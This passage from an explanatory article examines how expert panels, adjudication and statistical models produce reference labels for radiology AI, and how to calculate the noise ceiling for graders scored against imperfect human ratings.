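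Phadke and colleagues attribute the low agreement to legitimate differences in clinical judgment rather than measurement error. They may be right, but a set of impressions with more mistakes would be a fairer test.

Radiologists can disagree on individual cases and still show a clear preference overall. The independent radiologists had an alpha of only 0.03 on which impression was best, yet as a group they chose the radiologist's impression 29 percentage points more often than the general-purpose model's. Alpha counts agreement that comes from a shared preference like this as chance agreement. Such ratings can therefore help compare two AI systems over many cases even when they are nearly useless for deciding which of two particular texts is better.

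### Written rules and second readings

Radiologists can agree closely even when errors are rare, provided they know exactly what to look for. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two senior radiologists checked 95,582 Chinese reports for errors visible in the text alone, such as a fracture on the right that becomes a fracture on the left, or a finding in the description that is missing from the conclusion. Written definitions divided the errors into five types, and the radiologists did not judge how serious the errors were.

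Only 4.6% of the reports contained an error, but the two readers reached a kappa of 0.78 on whether an error was present. These figures imply that about two-thirds of the reports flagged by either reader were flagged by both. At a second hospital, the same readers reached a kappa of 0.85. The MAIRA-X reviewers, by contrast, rarely flagged the same sentence. A closed text and a written list of errors clearly help readers agree, although the comparison is loose because it is easier to agree on a report than on a sentence.

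Training readers on shared definitions does not ensure that they find every error. Wang and colleagues trained three other radiologists on the definitions, then gave them 300 reports with known errors. The most experienced of the three found and correctly classified 67% of the errors, and the least experienced 45%. Readers may have noticed some of the remaining errors but put them in the wrong category. Still, these were slips in plain text, and the readers knew that they were looking for errors. When one reader marks an error and another does not, the second may have missed it rather than disagreed.

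Wang and colleagues also had these three radiologists use a five-point scale to rate a language model's explanations of the errors in the 300 reports. About four months later, the radiologists rated the explanations for 90 of the reports again in a new order. Few studies of report errors have radiologists repeat a task. The intraclass correlations were above 0.89, both between the radiologists and between each radiologist's first and second ratings.

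This is far better than the agreement in most of the studies above, but the task was much easier. The model had already located and explained each error, so the radiologists only had to judge whether the explanation was sound. Their consistency does not show that they would find the same errors again if they searched the reports themselves. ReXVal cannot be used to test this either, because it contains only one set of counts from each radiologist.

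## How much does a panel of experts repair?

Because a single reader's judgment is unreliable, many studies combine several judgments into one label. This removes some of the random error, but a panel also develops its own labeling habits, and a second panel may label the same images differently.

Most panels are small. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 medical studies in which experts jointly decided each patient's diagnosis, and the most common panel had two members. In a later review of 318 studies, *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the median panel had three members, and 31% of the studies were testing software such as AI.

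### Turning several opinions into one label

The simplest rule for combining experts' labels is a majority vote. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* used this rule to test CheXNeXt, an early AI model for chest X-rays. Three chest specialists labeled 420 X-rays separately, and the majority view counted as the truth. Another rule labels a finding as present if any reader reports it.

Suppose three readers each have a 40% chance of seeing a subtle rib fracture, and each wrongly reports a fracture on 5% of X-rays without one. If their mistakes are independent, the rules give these results:

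| Rule | X-rays with a fracture that get the label "fracture" | X-rays without one that get the label "fracture" |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 40% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 35% | 0.7% |
| Any reader positive | 78% | 14% |

For a finding that most readers miss, a majority vote is slightly worse than a single reader. The "any reader positive" rule catches twice as many fractures but nearly triples the false alarms.

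In some studies, two readers work separately and a third, usually more senior, settles their disagreements, so all the hard cases depend on one person's opinion. In others, the readers meet and talk until they agree, or discuss the image anonymously online.

Statistical models can weight readers by their estimated accuracy, even when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. It starts with provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate how often each reader detects the finding and how often they report it wrongly. It then recalculates the probability that each image shows the finding, giving more weight to the readers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. This is called a latent class model because it treats the true label as a hidden category, which it infers from the readers' answers.

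For a single image, the calculation multiplies the odds of the finding by one ratio per reader. For a reader who reports the finding, the ratio is their detection rate divided by their false-alarm rate. For a reader who doesn't, it is the share of real findings they miss divided by the share of normal images they call normal.

Suppose 10% of images show a nodule. Reader A detects 90% of nodules and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, while readers B and C each detect 60% and have a false-alarm rate of 10%. If only A reports a nodule, the odds are

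(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.90 / 0.01) × (0.40 / 0.90)² = 1.98,

which is a probability of 66%. If B and C report one and A does not, the odds are 0.40 and the probability is 29%. The model sides with A both times, against the majority.

The standard version assumes that readers make their mistakes independently. If B and C trained together and both mistake the same blood vessels for nodules, the model may treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy and give less weight to A, who was right.

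### One round of adjudication

Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, used anonymous online adjudication, which works as follows:

1. Three radiologists read the X-ray separately. They mark each finding as present or absent and record details such as its location and severity.
2. If they agree on everything, the label is final. Otherwise, the X-ray goes to a round of discussion.
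3. In a random order, each radiologist opens the X-ray again, sees the others' labels and comments without their names, and enters a new label and comment.
4. If they still disagree, they go through a second round in a new random order.
5. If two rounds do not settle the matter, the majority of the latest labels decides.

In one case, most of the panel first thought the patient's heart was a normal size, and a majority vote at that point would have recorded it as normal. The radiologist who disagreed measured the heart's width relative to the chest and shared the result, which convinced the others that the heart was enlarged.

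*Deep Learning System for Diagnosis of Chest Conditions from Chest Radiograph* (2022), a patent application, describes a similar procedure in which readers can also draw on the image to show what they mean. The method is practical for busy radiologists because they don't have to be free at the same time, but an X-ray that goes through both rounds needs nine readings instead of three.

### Two panels, the same X-rays

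Duggan and colleagues tested whether a second panel would produce the same labels. They collected 1,100 chest X-rays from five hospitals in India, deliberately including many abnormal ones, and divided nine radiologists into two groups. Three radiologists from each group read every X-ray and adjudicated their disagreements, with no contact between the groups.

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the two sides. For single readers, the researchers repeatedly picked one radiologist at random from each side. The other columns compare the two panels' labels under each rule.

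| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any reader positive | Adjudicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Edema (at least moderate) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Averaged over the six findings, alpha was 0.37 for single readers, 0.52 for majority votes and 0.55 for adjudicated labels. Most of the improvement therefore came from taking majority votes, before any discussion.

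Discussion clearly improved agreement on fractures, where alpha rose from 0.64 to 0.74, and on edema, where it rose from 0.30 to 0.44. For nodules, alpha fell from 0.37 to 0.33. Radiologists could label a possible nodule "hedge" instead of "present" or "absent", and the second panel more often chose "hedge" where it might have said "absent". The researchers counted "hedge" as "present", so this caution looked like disagreement. But the alphas are reported without margins of error, and a change as small as 0.04 could also be chance.

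The agreement values depend on the images and the labeling rules. Single readers had an alpha of 0.37 for pneumothorax here, while the readers in *CheXthought* had a kappa of 0.92. Counting hedges as "present" may have lowered the alpha, and these X-rays may have been harder to read. Comparisons between columns are more reliable because every column uses the same images.

Discussion looked much more successful within each panel, where it settled 88% of disagreements within two rounds. RSNA's *AI Improves Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2019) reports a larger effect in a related Google project, where consensus rose from just over 41% after the first reading to almost 97% after adjudication.

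But agreement within one panel does not show that a second panel would agree. Three people who talk until they reach a consensus will usually reach one, even if it is wrong. In one of Duggan and colleagues' cases, some radiologists saw a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung and others did not. After discussion, two panels reached opposite conclusions about whether it was there, which a study with only one panel would have missed.

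The two panels also differed consistently. After adjudication, the second reported between 25 and 66 more positive X-rays than the first for each finding except fractures. Each panel had apparently settled on its own threshold for reporting a finding. More discussion within the panels could not remove that difference, because neither knew the other's threshold.

Most studies with a panel cannot detect this problem because they don't test whether the panel's decisions are reproducible. Only 17 of the 81 studies in the review by Bertens and colleagues did. A partial test doesn't require two panels to assess every patient. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of a common ear problem, split six experts into two panels and gave most patients to only one panel, but had both assess the same 20 patients. Twenty is too few for a precise estimate, but would probably reveal a large difference between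 the panels.

Researchers with many readings of the same images can also group those readings into different panels. Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, did this with eight radiologists' labels for the CheXpert test images. Agreement followed the same pattern as in *CheXthought*, above 90% for pneumothorax and low for pneumonia. If each panel has five members, as *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019) describes, any two panels share at least two radiologists, so they will tend to agree more than panels with no members in common.

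### Why one rule does not suit every finding

Duggan and colleagues trace the disagreements to three causes, which explain why the best rule differs from finding to finding.

Radiologists disagree about fractures mainly because some of them miss one. A radiologist can overlook a thin crack in a rib but usually accepts it once someone points it out. The first panel eventually labeled every disputed fracture "present". Since the reader who reports a fracture is usually right, the "any reader positive" rule works well. Without any discussion, it reached an alpha of 0.75, matching adjudication.

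Readers disagree about edema and an enlarged heart mainly because they set different thresholds. They see the same faint lines in the lungs, for example, but disagree about whether the lines are prominent enough to count. The "any reader positive" rule would let the reader with the lowest threshold decide. A written cutoff is more useful. Duggan and colleagues had already found that radiologists often disagreed about whether an X-ray showed mild edema or none, so they asked only about edema that was at least moderate. Even with that cutoff, single readers had an alpha of just 0.23.

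Discussion can reveal such differences. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three specialists grade retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. During adjudication, the specialists discovered that some of them had been counting fatty deposits up to twice as far from the center of vision as the study's protocol allowed, and they reassessed the affected photographs. Without discussion, this difference in rules would have looked like ordinary disagreement about the images.

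Airspace opacity is mainly hard to classify. Everyone sees the white area, but it could be infection, fluid or a partly collapsed lung. Duggan and colleagues list 51 X-rays on which the first panel was divided between opacity and edema. After discussion, the panel labeled 20 as opacity, 11 as edema, 15 as both and 5 as neither. Agreement between the two panels did not improve, with an alpha of 0.62 before discussion and 0.61 after. The X-ray may not contain enough information to decide, in which case a majority vote is as good as a long discussion, and a CT scan would be better than either.

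Nodules present all three problems. They are easy to miss, a faint one may not be real, and a real finding may turn out to be something other than a nodule.

Radiologists disagree for the same reasons when they mark errors in reports. One reader may overlook an error, such as a switch from left to right, which a second reader can fix by pointing to the words. Readers also set different thresholds for clinical significance. In the MAIRA-X study, senior radiologists later rejected many of the errors that had been marked critical, so an "any reader positive" rule would have exaggerated the number of dangerous reports. Finally, readers may classify the same error differently, as a false finding or a wrong location, but counting only total errors avoids this disagreement.

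### What better labels do to a model's score

Krause and colleagues measured how adjudication changed the apparent accuracy of an AI model. The three retina specialists first graded 1,958 photographs separately, on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe form, and then met to resolve their disagreements. Adjudication changed the majority's grade on 113 of the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade, raising it on 97 and lowering it on 16. The majority had missed 25 of the 210 photographs that the panel graded as moderate disease or worse.

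The researchers then evaluated three versions of their model against both sets of labels using the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | AUC with majority labels | AUC with adjudicated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
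| Original, with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

These figures are for detecting moderate or worse disease. Adjudication lowered the scores of the first two models and left the third unchanged. With majority labels, the third model seems only 0.008 better than the second, but with adjudicated labels the difference is 0.026. A developer who had only the majority labels might have concluded that the last set of changes was hardly worth making.

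The effect of sharper images was clearest for mild disease. Increasing the resolution raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 with adjudicated labels, but by only about 0.01 with majority labels. The likely reason is that mild disease can consist of a few microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that fill a pixel or less in a low-resolution image. The majority had labeled 58 of the 125 mild cases as healthy, so grading against majority labels would have counted correct detections in those cases as errors.

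Adjudicated labels also gave narrower margins of error, which made it easier to tell whether a change had helped. However, the developers had chosen the model's settings using 3,737 other photographs adjudicated by the same method, so the final model may have suited this kind of label particularly well.

In *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models*, Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues (2019) applied adjudication to chest X-rays. Panels of three radiologists decided the labels for 1,818 test images from a group of Indian hospitals and 1,962 from ChestX-ray14, a public collection. Four other radiologists read the same images for comparison. In at least one X-ray, the model and the panel both identified a pneumothorax that all four had missed. If those four had supplied the reference standard, the model's correct answer would have counted as a false positive.

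A model's score can change a great deal between test sets even when both are carefully labeled by the same method. The AUC for nodules and masses was 0.72 on the hospital images, after adjustment for the usual mix of patients, and 0.91 on the public ones. Radiologists' performance varied too. *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (Steiner and Shetty, 2019) reports that the same radiologists detected about 79% of pneumothoraces in the public images but only 52% in the hospital ones, which suggests that the hospital cases were harder.

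Neither study could check the panel against the patient's actual condition. *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance* (Huh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) did so with X-rays from 50 patients with laboratory-confirmed lung cancer and 50 people with normal CT scans. Ten chest radiologists read the X-rays. The researchers combined their answers into labels in several ways, then used each set of labels to score a commercial AI model and ten other radiologists.

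| Reference standard | Share of cancers labeled correctly | Radiologists' measured accuracy | AI's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and CT results | 100% | 80.3% | 91.0% |
| Most experienced expert | 70.2% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Majority of seven | 68.8% | 86.5% | 88.6% |
| Consensus of two | 62.2% | 84.7% | 87.9% |
| Consensus of three | 60.4% | 84.8% | 85.9% |
| Latent class model, all ten | 72.6% | 87.3% | 92.7% |

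Every panel missed more than a quarter of the cancers. Eight of the 50 tumors (16%) were not visible on the X-ray, which explains only some of the misses. The latent class model did best, though it used more experts than the other methods. The two consensus panels found fewer cancers than the most experienced expert alone. That doesn't prove that discussion did harm, because each was a single panel made up of different people.

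The AI was actually 10.7 percentage points more accurate than the radiologists. Its measured lead shrank to 2.1 points with the majority vote as the reference standard, and to 1.1 with the consensus of three. The radiologists tended to miss the same tumors as the experts, so the labels counted many of their misses as correct. The AI found some of those tumors and was marked wrong. It raised no false alarms on the normal X-rays, so every "false alarm" under the majority labels was a real cancer that the experts had missed.

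An imperfect panel, like a faulty reference report, can therefore make a model look better than it is if the model shares the panel's mistakes, or worse if it avoids them. The patent application warns that majority labels may overstate a model's accuracy, as they did for Krause and colleagues' first two models. Most of the panels understated the accuracy of Huh and colleagues' AI.

### Objections to panels

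Critics have long worried that the most senior or outspoken panel member decides the outcome. Anonymous written comments are a reasonable remedy because they hide rank and personality and force readers to point to something in the image. But they don't hide how the others voted, so a reader who sees two colleagues on the other side may give in without being persuaded. In Duggan and colleagues' first panel, most disputed nodules that the majority had called absent stayed absent, and the labels alone can't show whether the dissenters changed their minds or gave in.

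A related objection is that consensus hides real uncertainty. Duggan and colleagues' panels still disagreed about some X-rays after the final round of discussion, including one with possible edema, and a majority vote decided the final label. In the finished dataset, such a label looks the same as a unanimous one. Keeping each reader's independent first answer partly solves this, because other researchers can then see which labels were disputed and what discussion changed. Many studies don't report enough to judge even the method. Only 29 of the 81 studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed explained how the panel handled disagreements.

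Discussion may also lead a panel to create its own definitions. The specialists in Krause and colleagues' study found that the official definitions left gray areas, so they agreed on more precise ones. All three said afterward that they had worked more precisely than doctors usually do in everyday practice. The more precise definitions probably made their labels more consistent, but another panel could have resolved the same gray areas differently. Publishing the extra definitions would at least let a second panel apply them.

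The panel should also not see the answers of the program it is testing. If it does, the program's mistakes can enter the reference standard, a problem known as *incorporation bias*. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* is an extreme case. It compared an AI model with the people who grade retinal photographs in a national screening program. When the AI and the human grader agreed on the severity of an image that had not gone to adjudication, the researchers took their shared answer as correct, even if both had made the same mistake.

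The usual remedy is to withhold the program's output from the panel. In the review by Bertens and colleagues, 32 of the 53 studies that addressed the question withheld at least one test result. Two had the panel decide twice, first without the result of the test under study and then with it, which shows how much the result influenced its decision. The same precaution would help in studies of automated graders, such as the one in which radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions.

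Blinding doesn't prevent errors that come from shared training, which can lead radiologists to miss the same things even if they never communicate. Adding readers reduces only the errors that differ between them, and the usual formula for averaging assumes that errors do differ. In Huh and colleagues' study, increasing the panel from three experts to nine raised the share of cancers found from 65.3% to only 68.0%.

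Evidence from outside the image can reveal such mistakes. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, radiologists used CT scans to establish which of seven abnormalities each patient had. They then decided whether each abnormality was visible on the patient's X-ray, so that the AI would not lose points for missing something no one could see. This second step still relied on their judgment, and knowing what to look for may have made faint findings seem more obvious than they were.

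Some of the errors that graders count depend on judgments that evidence cannot settle. A CT scan can show whether a patient had an effusion, but it cannot show whether leaving the effusion out of the report was clinically significant, and a second panel can reasonably decide that differently.

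## What is a noise ceiling, and how is it calculated?

The noise ceiling is the highest score that a perfect grader could expect to reach against imperfect human labels. Researchers can estimate it without knowing the right answers, using how much the experts agree with each other and assumptions about how they make mistakes.

### True values, errors and reliability

The usual calculation comes from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires. It treats each rating as a sum:

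rating = true value + reader's error

The Personality Project's *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* illustrates this with students who flip a coin before reporting their ages, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. Every answer is wrong, but the errors average out to zero and are unrelated to a student's real age, so the average of ten answers from the same student will usually be close to the truth.

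How much the coin matters depends on the class. It adds a variance of 1 to the answers. If the students' real ages also have a variance of 1, only half of the variance in the answers reflects real differences in age. In an evening class where ages have a variance of 100, the share is 99%. This share is the *reliability* of the ratings:

reliability = variance of true values / variance of ratings

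When radiologists count errors, the "true value" for a report is the average count that an unlimited number of similar radiologists would give it. This can differ from the medical truth, because a mistake that all of them would overlook is not counted.

Nobody can observe true values directly, but a second reader lets us estimate reliability. Two readers' counts for a report contain the same true value and different errors. If the errors are unrelated and equally large on average, the correlation between the two readers' counts equals the reliability of one reader. A correlation of 0.54 then means that 54% of the variance in one reader's counts comes from real differences between reports and 46% from error.

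### The square-root rule

Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that errors of measurement weaken, or *attenuate*, the correlation between two quantities. The noise ceiling follows from this result.

Suppose a perfect grader outputs the true value, T, for every report, and a reader's rating is T + E. Because the error E is unrelated to T, the covariance between the grader's output and the rating is just the variance of T. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

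r = Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(T + E)) = √(Var(T) / Var(T + E)) = √reliability

With a reliability of 0.54, a perfect grader would have an expected correlation of √0.54 = 0.73 with one reader. This is higher than the correlation of 0.54 between two readers because only one of the two sets of scores contains error.

A grader's expected correlation with one reader is its correlation with the true values multiplied by the ceiling. If a grader has a correlation of 0.80 with the true values and the ceiling is 0.73, its expected correlation with one reader is 0.80 × 0.73 = 0.58. Dividing 0.58 by 0.73 recovers the 0.80, which is called correcting for attenuation. If the reliability estimate used to calculate the ceiling is wrong, the corrected correlation will be wrong too.

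### Averaging several readers

Most studies compare a grader with the average of several readers, which is more reliable than any one of them. Averaging *k* readers leaves the true values unchanged and divides the variance of the errors by *k*. If *r* is the correlation between two readers, this gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the mean of *k* readers = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

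For six readers with a pairwise correlation of 0.54, the reliability of their mean is 3.24 / 3.70 = 0.88, and the ceiling is √0.88 = 0.94. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of readers, using two correlations that Li and colleagues calculated for one set of ReXVal candidates, 0.54 for significant false findings and 0.16 for insignificant ones.

| Readers averaged | Ceiling if readers correlate at 0.54 | Ceiling if readers correlate at 0.16 |
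|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

The average of several readers' ratings can therefore be useful even when individual readers agree poorly. The average of six readers whose ratings correlate at only 0.16 has the same ceiling as a single reader from a group whose ratings correlate at 0.54.

When different people rate different items, researchers can randomly split each item's ratings into two halves, correlate the averages of the halves, and apply the formula with *k* = 2. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) did this with ratings of how safe a street looked in a photograph, using about seven ratings per image. The halves correlated at 0.356, so the full set had a reliability of 0.525 and a ceiling a little above 0.7. The model reached only 0.26. Without the ceiling, the low correlation between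 raters might have hidden the fact that most of this shortfall came from the model rather than from disagreement among raters.

The basic formulas also assume that every item is equally hard to rate. Error counts probably violate this assumption, since readers have more to disagree about in a report with five errors than in one with none. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) allows for such differences. It divides the variance among each item's ratings by the number of ratings, then averages the results across items to estimate the error remaining in the items' mean ratings. Subtracting this average from the variance of the means leaves the variance of the true values, and the ceiling follows as before.

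Cumlin tested the method on four datasets by splitting the raters of each into two groups. If the method works, the square of the estimated ceiling for one group's averages should equal the correlation between the two groups. The two figures were both 0.80 for one set of speech recordings, both 0.73 for movie ratings, and 0.26 and 0.30 for a noisier set of recordings. A standard intraclass correlation gave 0.90 for the movies, probably because some movies had far more ratings than others.

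### Can a grader exceed inter-reader agreement?

Many researchers treat agreement between people as the upper limit on a program's performance. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators "approximates an upper bound for a classifier performance." Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) describe the claim as common and use simulations to argue against it in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

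The table above contradicts this claim. When readers correlate with one another at 0.54, the ceiling is 0.73 for a grader compared with one of them and 0.94 for a grader compared with the mean of six. A grader can therefore agree with readers better than they agree with one another without reproducing anyone's mistakes, as long as it makes fewer mistakes than they do.

A grader that is no better than a typical reader will still correlate more strongly with the average of several readers' scores than two readers correlate with each other. Its expected correlation with the mean of six readers is √(0.54 × 0.88) = 0.69. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) calls this the "human-like ceiling" and distinguishes it from the theoretical ceiling for a perfect program.

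Uto tested both formulas on simulated essays, each with a known true score from 0 to 10 and two raters. Uto measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. At the highest noise level, agreement was only 0.48 between the two raters but 0.80 between the true scores and the raters' rounded average. The square-root rule had predicted 0.81 for the second figure.

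Real essay scores show the same pattern. In ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, agreement between two raters averaged 0.50 across six aspects of writing, and Uto estimated a ceiling of 0.82. A standard scoring program reached 0.54. A stronger one reached about 0.69, although its developers had divided the essays differently. Both programs scored above the agreement between raters but well below the ceiling.

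The gap between the ceilings for a human-like program and a perfect one widens as the panel grows. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used ratings of spoken fluency from 80 trained raters, whose average had a reliability of 0.979. The ceiling for a perfect program was therefore 0.99. The human-like ceiling was only 0.60, close to the 0.62 that the researchers measured between single raters and the consensus.

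Studies sometimes treat an advantage that comes from averaging as evidence that a program is better than an expert. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a language model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the mean scores of 16 experts, well above the typical correlation between two experts. But an ordinary seventeenth expert would also have agreed more with the mean than with a single colleague. A fairer comparison would correlate each expert's scores with the mean of the other 15.

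### The ceiling for yes-or-no labels

Pass/fail judgments need a different model because their errors don't average out to zero. All the errors on a given report go in the same direction. For example, every reader who misjudges a faulty report passes it.

Suppose each reader judges 90% of reports correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Two readers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A perfect grader agrees with one reader whenever that reader is right, so its ceiling is 90%. A majority of three readers is right when all three or exactly two are right, which happens 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of the time, so the perfect grader's ceiling against that majority is also 97.2%.

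The same reasoning applies to imperfect graders. Let *g* be the grader's true accuracy and *a* the accuracy of the labels. With only two possible answers, the grader matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

apparent accuracy = *ga* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *a*)

A grader that is right 95% of the time has an apparent accuracy of 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% against one reader, and 92.5% against the majority of three. A grader as good as a reader (*g* = 0.90) scores 82% against another reader, which is also how often two readers agree. A better grader could score up to 90% against one reader, so the agreement between readers is not the limit.

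Imperfect labels also shrink the measured differences between graders. The formula has a slope of 2*a* − 1, so a true improvement of 10 percentage points appears as 8 points with labels that are 90% accurate, and as 4 points with labels that are 70% accurate.

If researchers know the accuracy of the labels, they can work backward:

*g* = (apparent accuracy − (1 − *a*)) / (2*a* − 1)

Researchers can estimate the accuracy *a* of two equally accurate readers from the rate *A* at which they agree, using *a* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2. Agreement of 82% gives an accuracy of 90%. The formula assumes that the readers make mistakes independently, and it can't be used to test that assumption.

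If a grader's errors are independent of the errors in the human labels, imperfect labels make any grader that is right more than half the time look less accurate than it is. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses similar reasoning to treat accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy.

The bound can fail when people check a program's decisions directly instead of labeling the reports themselves. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for this case. If checkers approve a share *s* of correct decisions and a share *α* of wrong ones, and the program's true accuracy is *θ*, they approve *sθ* + *α*(1 − *θ*) of all decisions.

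Radiologists who could see RadMatch's decisions confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. If they approved 98% of correct decisions and 50% of wrong ones, the share of counted errors that were real would be (0.936 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50), or 91%. These two approval rates are invented to illustrate how lenient checking can make a grader look better than it is.

Medical researchers have long used similar corrections to assess diagnostic tests. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares three of them. All three require researchers to know the reference standard's accuracy from another source, and assume that the standard's errors are independent of the new test's errors.

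### Upper and lower estimates

Instead of relying on a formula, researchers can bracket the ceiling using the readers' own ratings. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, developed such a method for neuroscience, where they scored models of the brain by their average correlation with recordings from individual volunteers. Applied to six readers of radiology reports, it works as follows:

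1. Rescale each reader's counts to have the same mean and spread.
2. For the upper estimate, average all six readers, correlate this average with each reader in turn, and take the mean of the six correlations.
3. For the lower estimate, correlate each reader with the average of the other five, and take the mean again.

The upper estimate is higher than a perfect grader would score, because the average includes each reader's own errors, which no grader could know in advance. However, no set of scores for these reports can have a higher average correlation with the six readers. The lower estimate is too low because an average of five readers still contains some error.

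For readers who correlate at 0.54, the expected estimates of the ceiling are 0.68 and 0.79, and the theoretical value is 0.73. For readers who correlate at 0.16, the expected estimates are 0.28 and 0.55, and the theoretical value is 0.40. The estimates are further apart when readers agree less, so this method locates the ceiling less precisely.

A grader that scores below the lower estimate probably has room for improvement. If it scores between the lower and upper estimates, its remaining faults may be undetectable with the existing data. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that finding them would take more data.

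This bracket applies to the average of a grader's correlations with individual readers. If the grader is instead correlated with the readers' mean, the ceiling for the same six readers is 0.94.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), which compares language models with people on 20 tasks, overlooks this difference. It estimates the highest possible correlation with the averaged human ratings by correlating individual people's ratings with that average. For our six readers, this method would give about 0.79. The paper attributes any model scores above its limits to estimation error, but a good enough model would exceed those limits even with unlimited data.

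*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the leave-one-out correlation as the standard for a typical person's performance, and the square root of the reliability of the average rating as the standard for an ideal model's.

Overlap between groups of raters can inflate a reliability estimate. Cumlin examined a method that correlates the average rating from a random half of the raters with the average from all of them. For one set of speech recordings, it gave a reliability of 0.72, although two separate groups of raters correlated at only 0.30. Even if every rating were random, the method would give about 0.71, because the full set includes the half it is compared with.

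### Why rank correlations and kappa need simulation

The square-root rule follows from how variances add, so it holds for Pearson's *r* but not, in general, for Kendall's tau or kappa.

If true values and errors both follow a bell curve, tau equals (2/π) × arcsin(*r*). A correlation of 0.54 between readers then corresponds to a tau of 0.36, and the ceiling of 0.73 against one reader to a tau of 0.53. Applying the square-root rule directly to tau would give √0.36 = 0.60, which is too high.

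Error counts are small whole numbers with many ties, so they don't follow a bell curve. Ties can lower the ceiling even when the readers rank the reports correctly. Suppose half the reports are flawless and half contain one error. The readers' average error counts are higher for every flawed report than for any flawless one, and no two averages are equal. A perfect grader gives only two different scores, so its tau-b with those averages is 0.71 instead of 1.

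Ties can also make a worse program look better. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, two crude models that predicted many tied values had significantly higher Spearman rank correlations with the noisy data than the model that had generated it. When the researchers used tau-a, a version of Kendall's tau that does not adjust for ties, the true model had the highest correlation.

Kappa has a different problem because it depends on how common errors are. The next table assumes, as before, that each reader correctly judges 90% of reports with an error and 90% of reports without one. A perfect grader therefore agrees with a reader on 90% of reports in every case, but its kappa varies.

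| Share of reports with an error | Kappa between two readers | Square root of that kappa | Perfect grader's kappa with one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 2% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The rule works when half the reports contain errors but doesn't work when errors are rare. In the last row, the readers fail 11.6% of reports and the perfect grader fails only 2%, which limits how high their kappa can be.

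For these measures, simulation is safer than a formula:

1. Choose a realistic set of true error counts for the reports.
2. Generate imaginary readers who miss some errors and invent others. Adjust their error rates until they agree with one another, and use each label, about as often as the real readers do.
3. Treat the true counts as a grader's output, and score them against the imaginary readers in exactly the way the study scores real graders.
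4. Repeat this thousands of times. The average score is the ceiling, and the spread shows how far a perfect grader could land from it by chance.

The result depends on the imaginary readers' habits, so it is worth trying several plausible sets of them.

Quadratic weighted kappa is a partial exception. Uto shows that its ceiling is close to the square root of the reliability if the grader's scores have the same mean and spread as the readers' average. In simulations on an 11-point scale, the approximation behind this result was off by an average of 0.005. Uto did not test it on very uneven distributions or on scales with few steps, and counts of rare errors are both very uneven and limited to a few values.

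### When the assumptions fail

The most serious assumption is that readers make unrelated mistakes. If they share a blind spot, it raises their agreement, and the calculation treats it as part of the true value. Suppose that, of the 54% of variance that readers appear to share, only 40 points reflect real errors in the reports and 14 reflect a shared habit. The formula still gives a ceiling of 0.94 against the mean of six readers, but a grader that was right about every report would reach only 0.81. Adding more readers could not raise that grader's score above 0.86.

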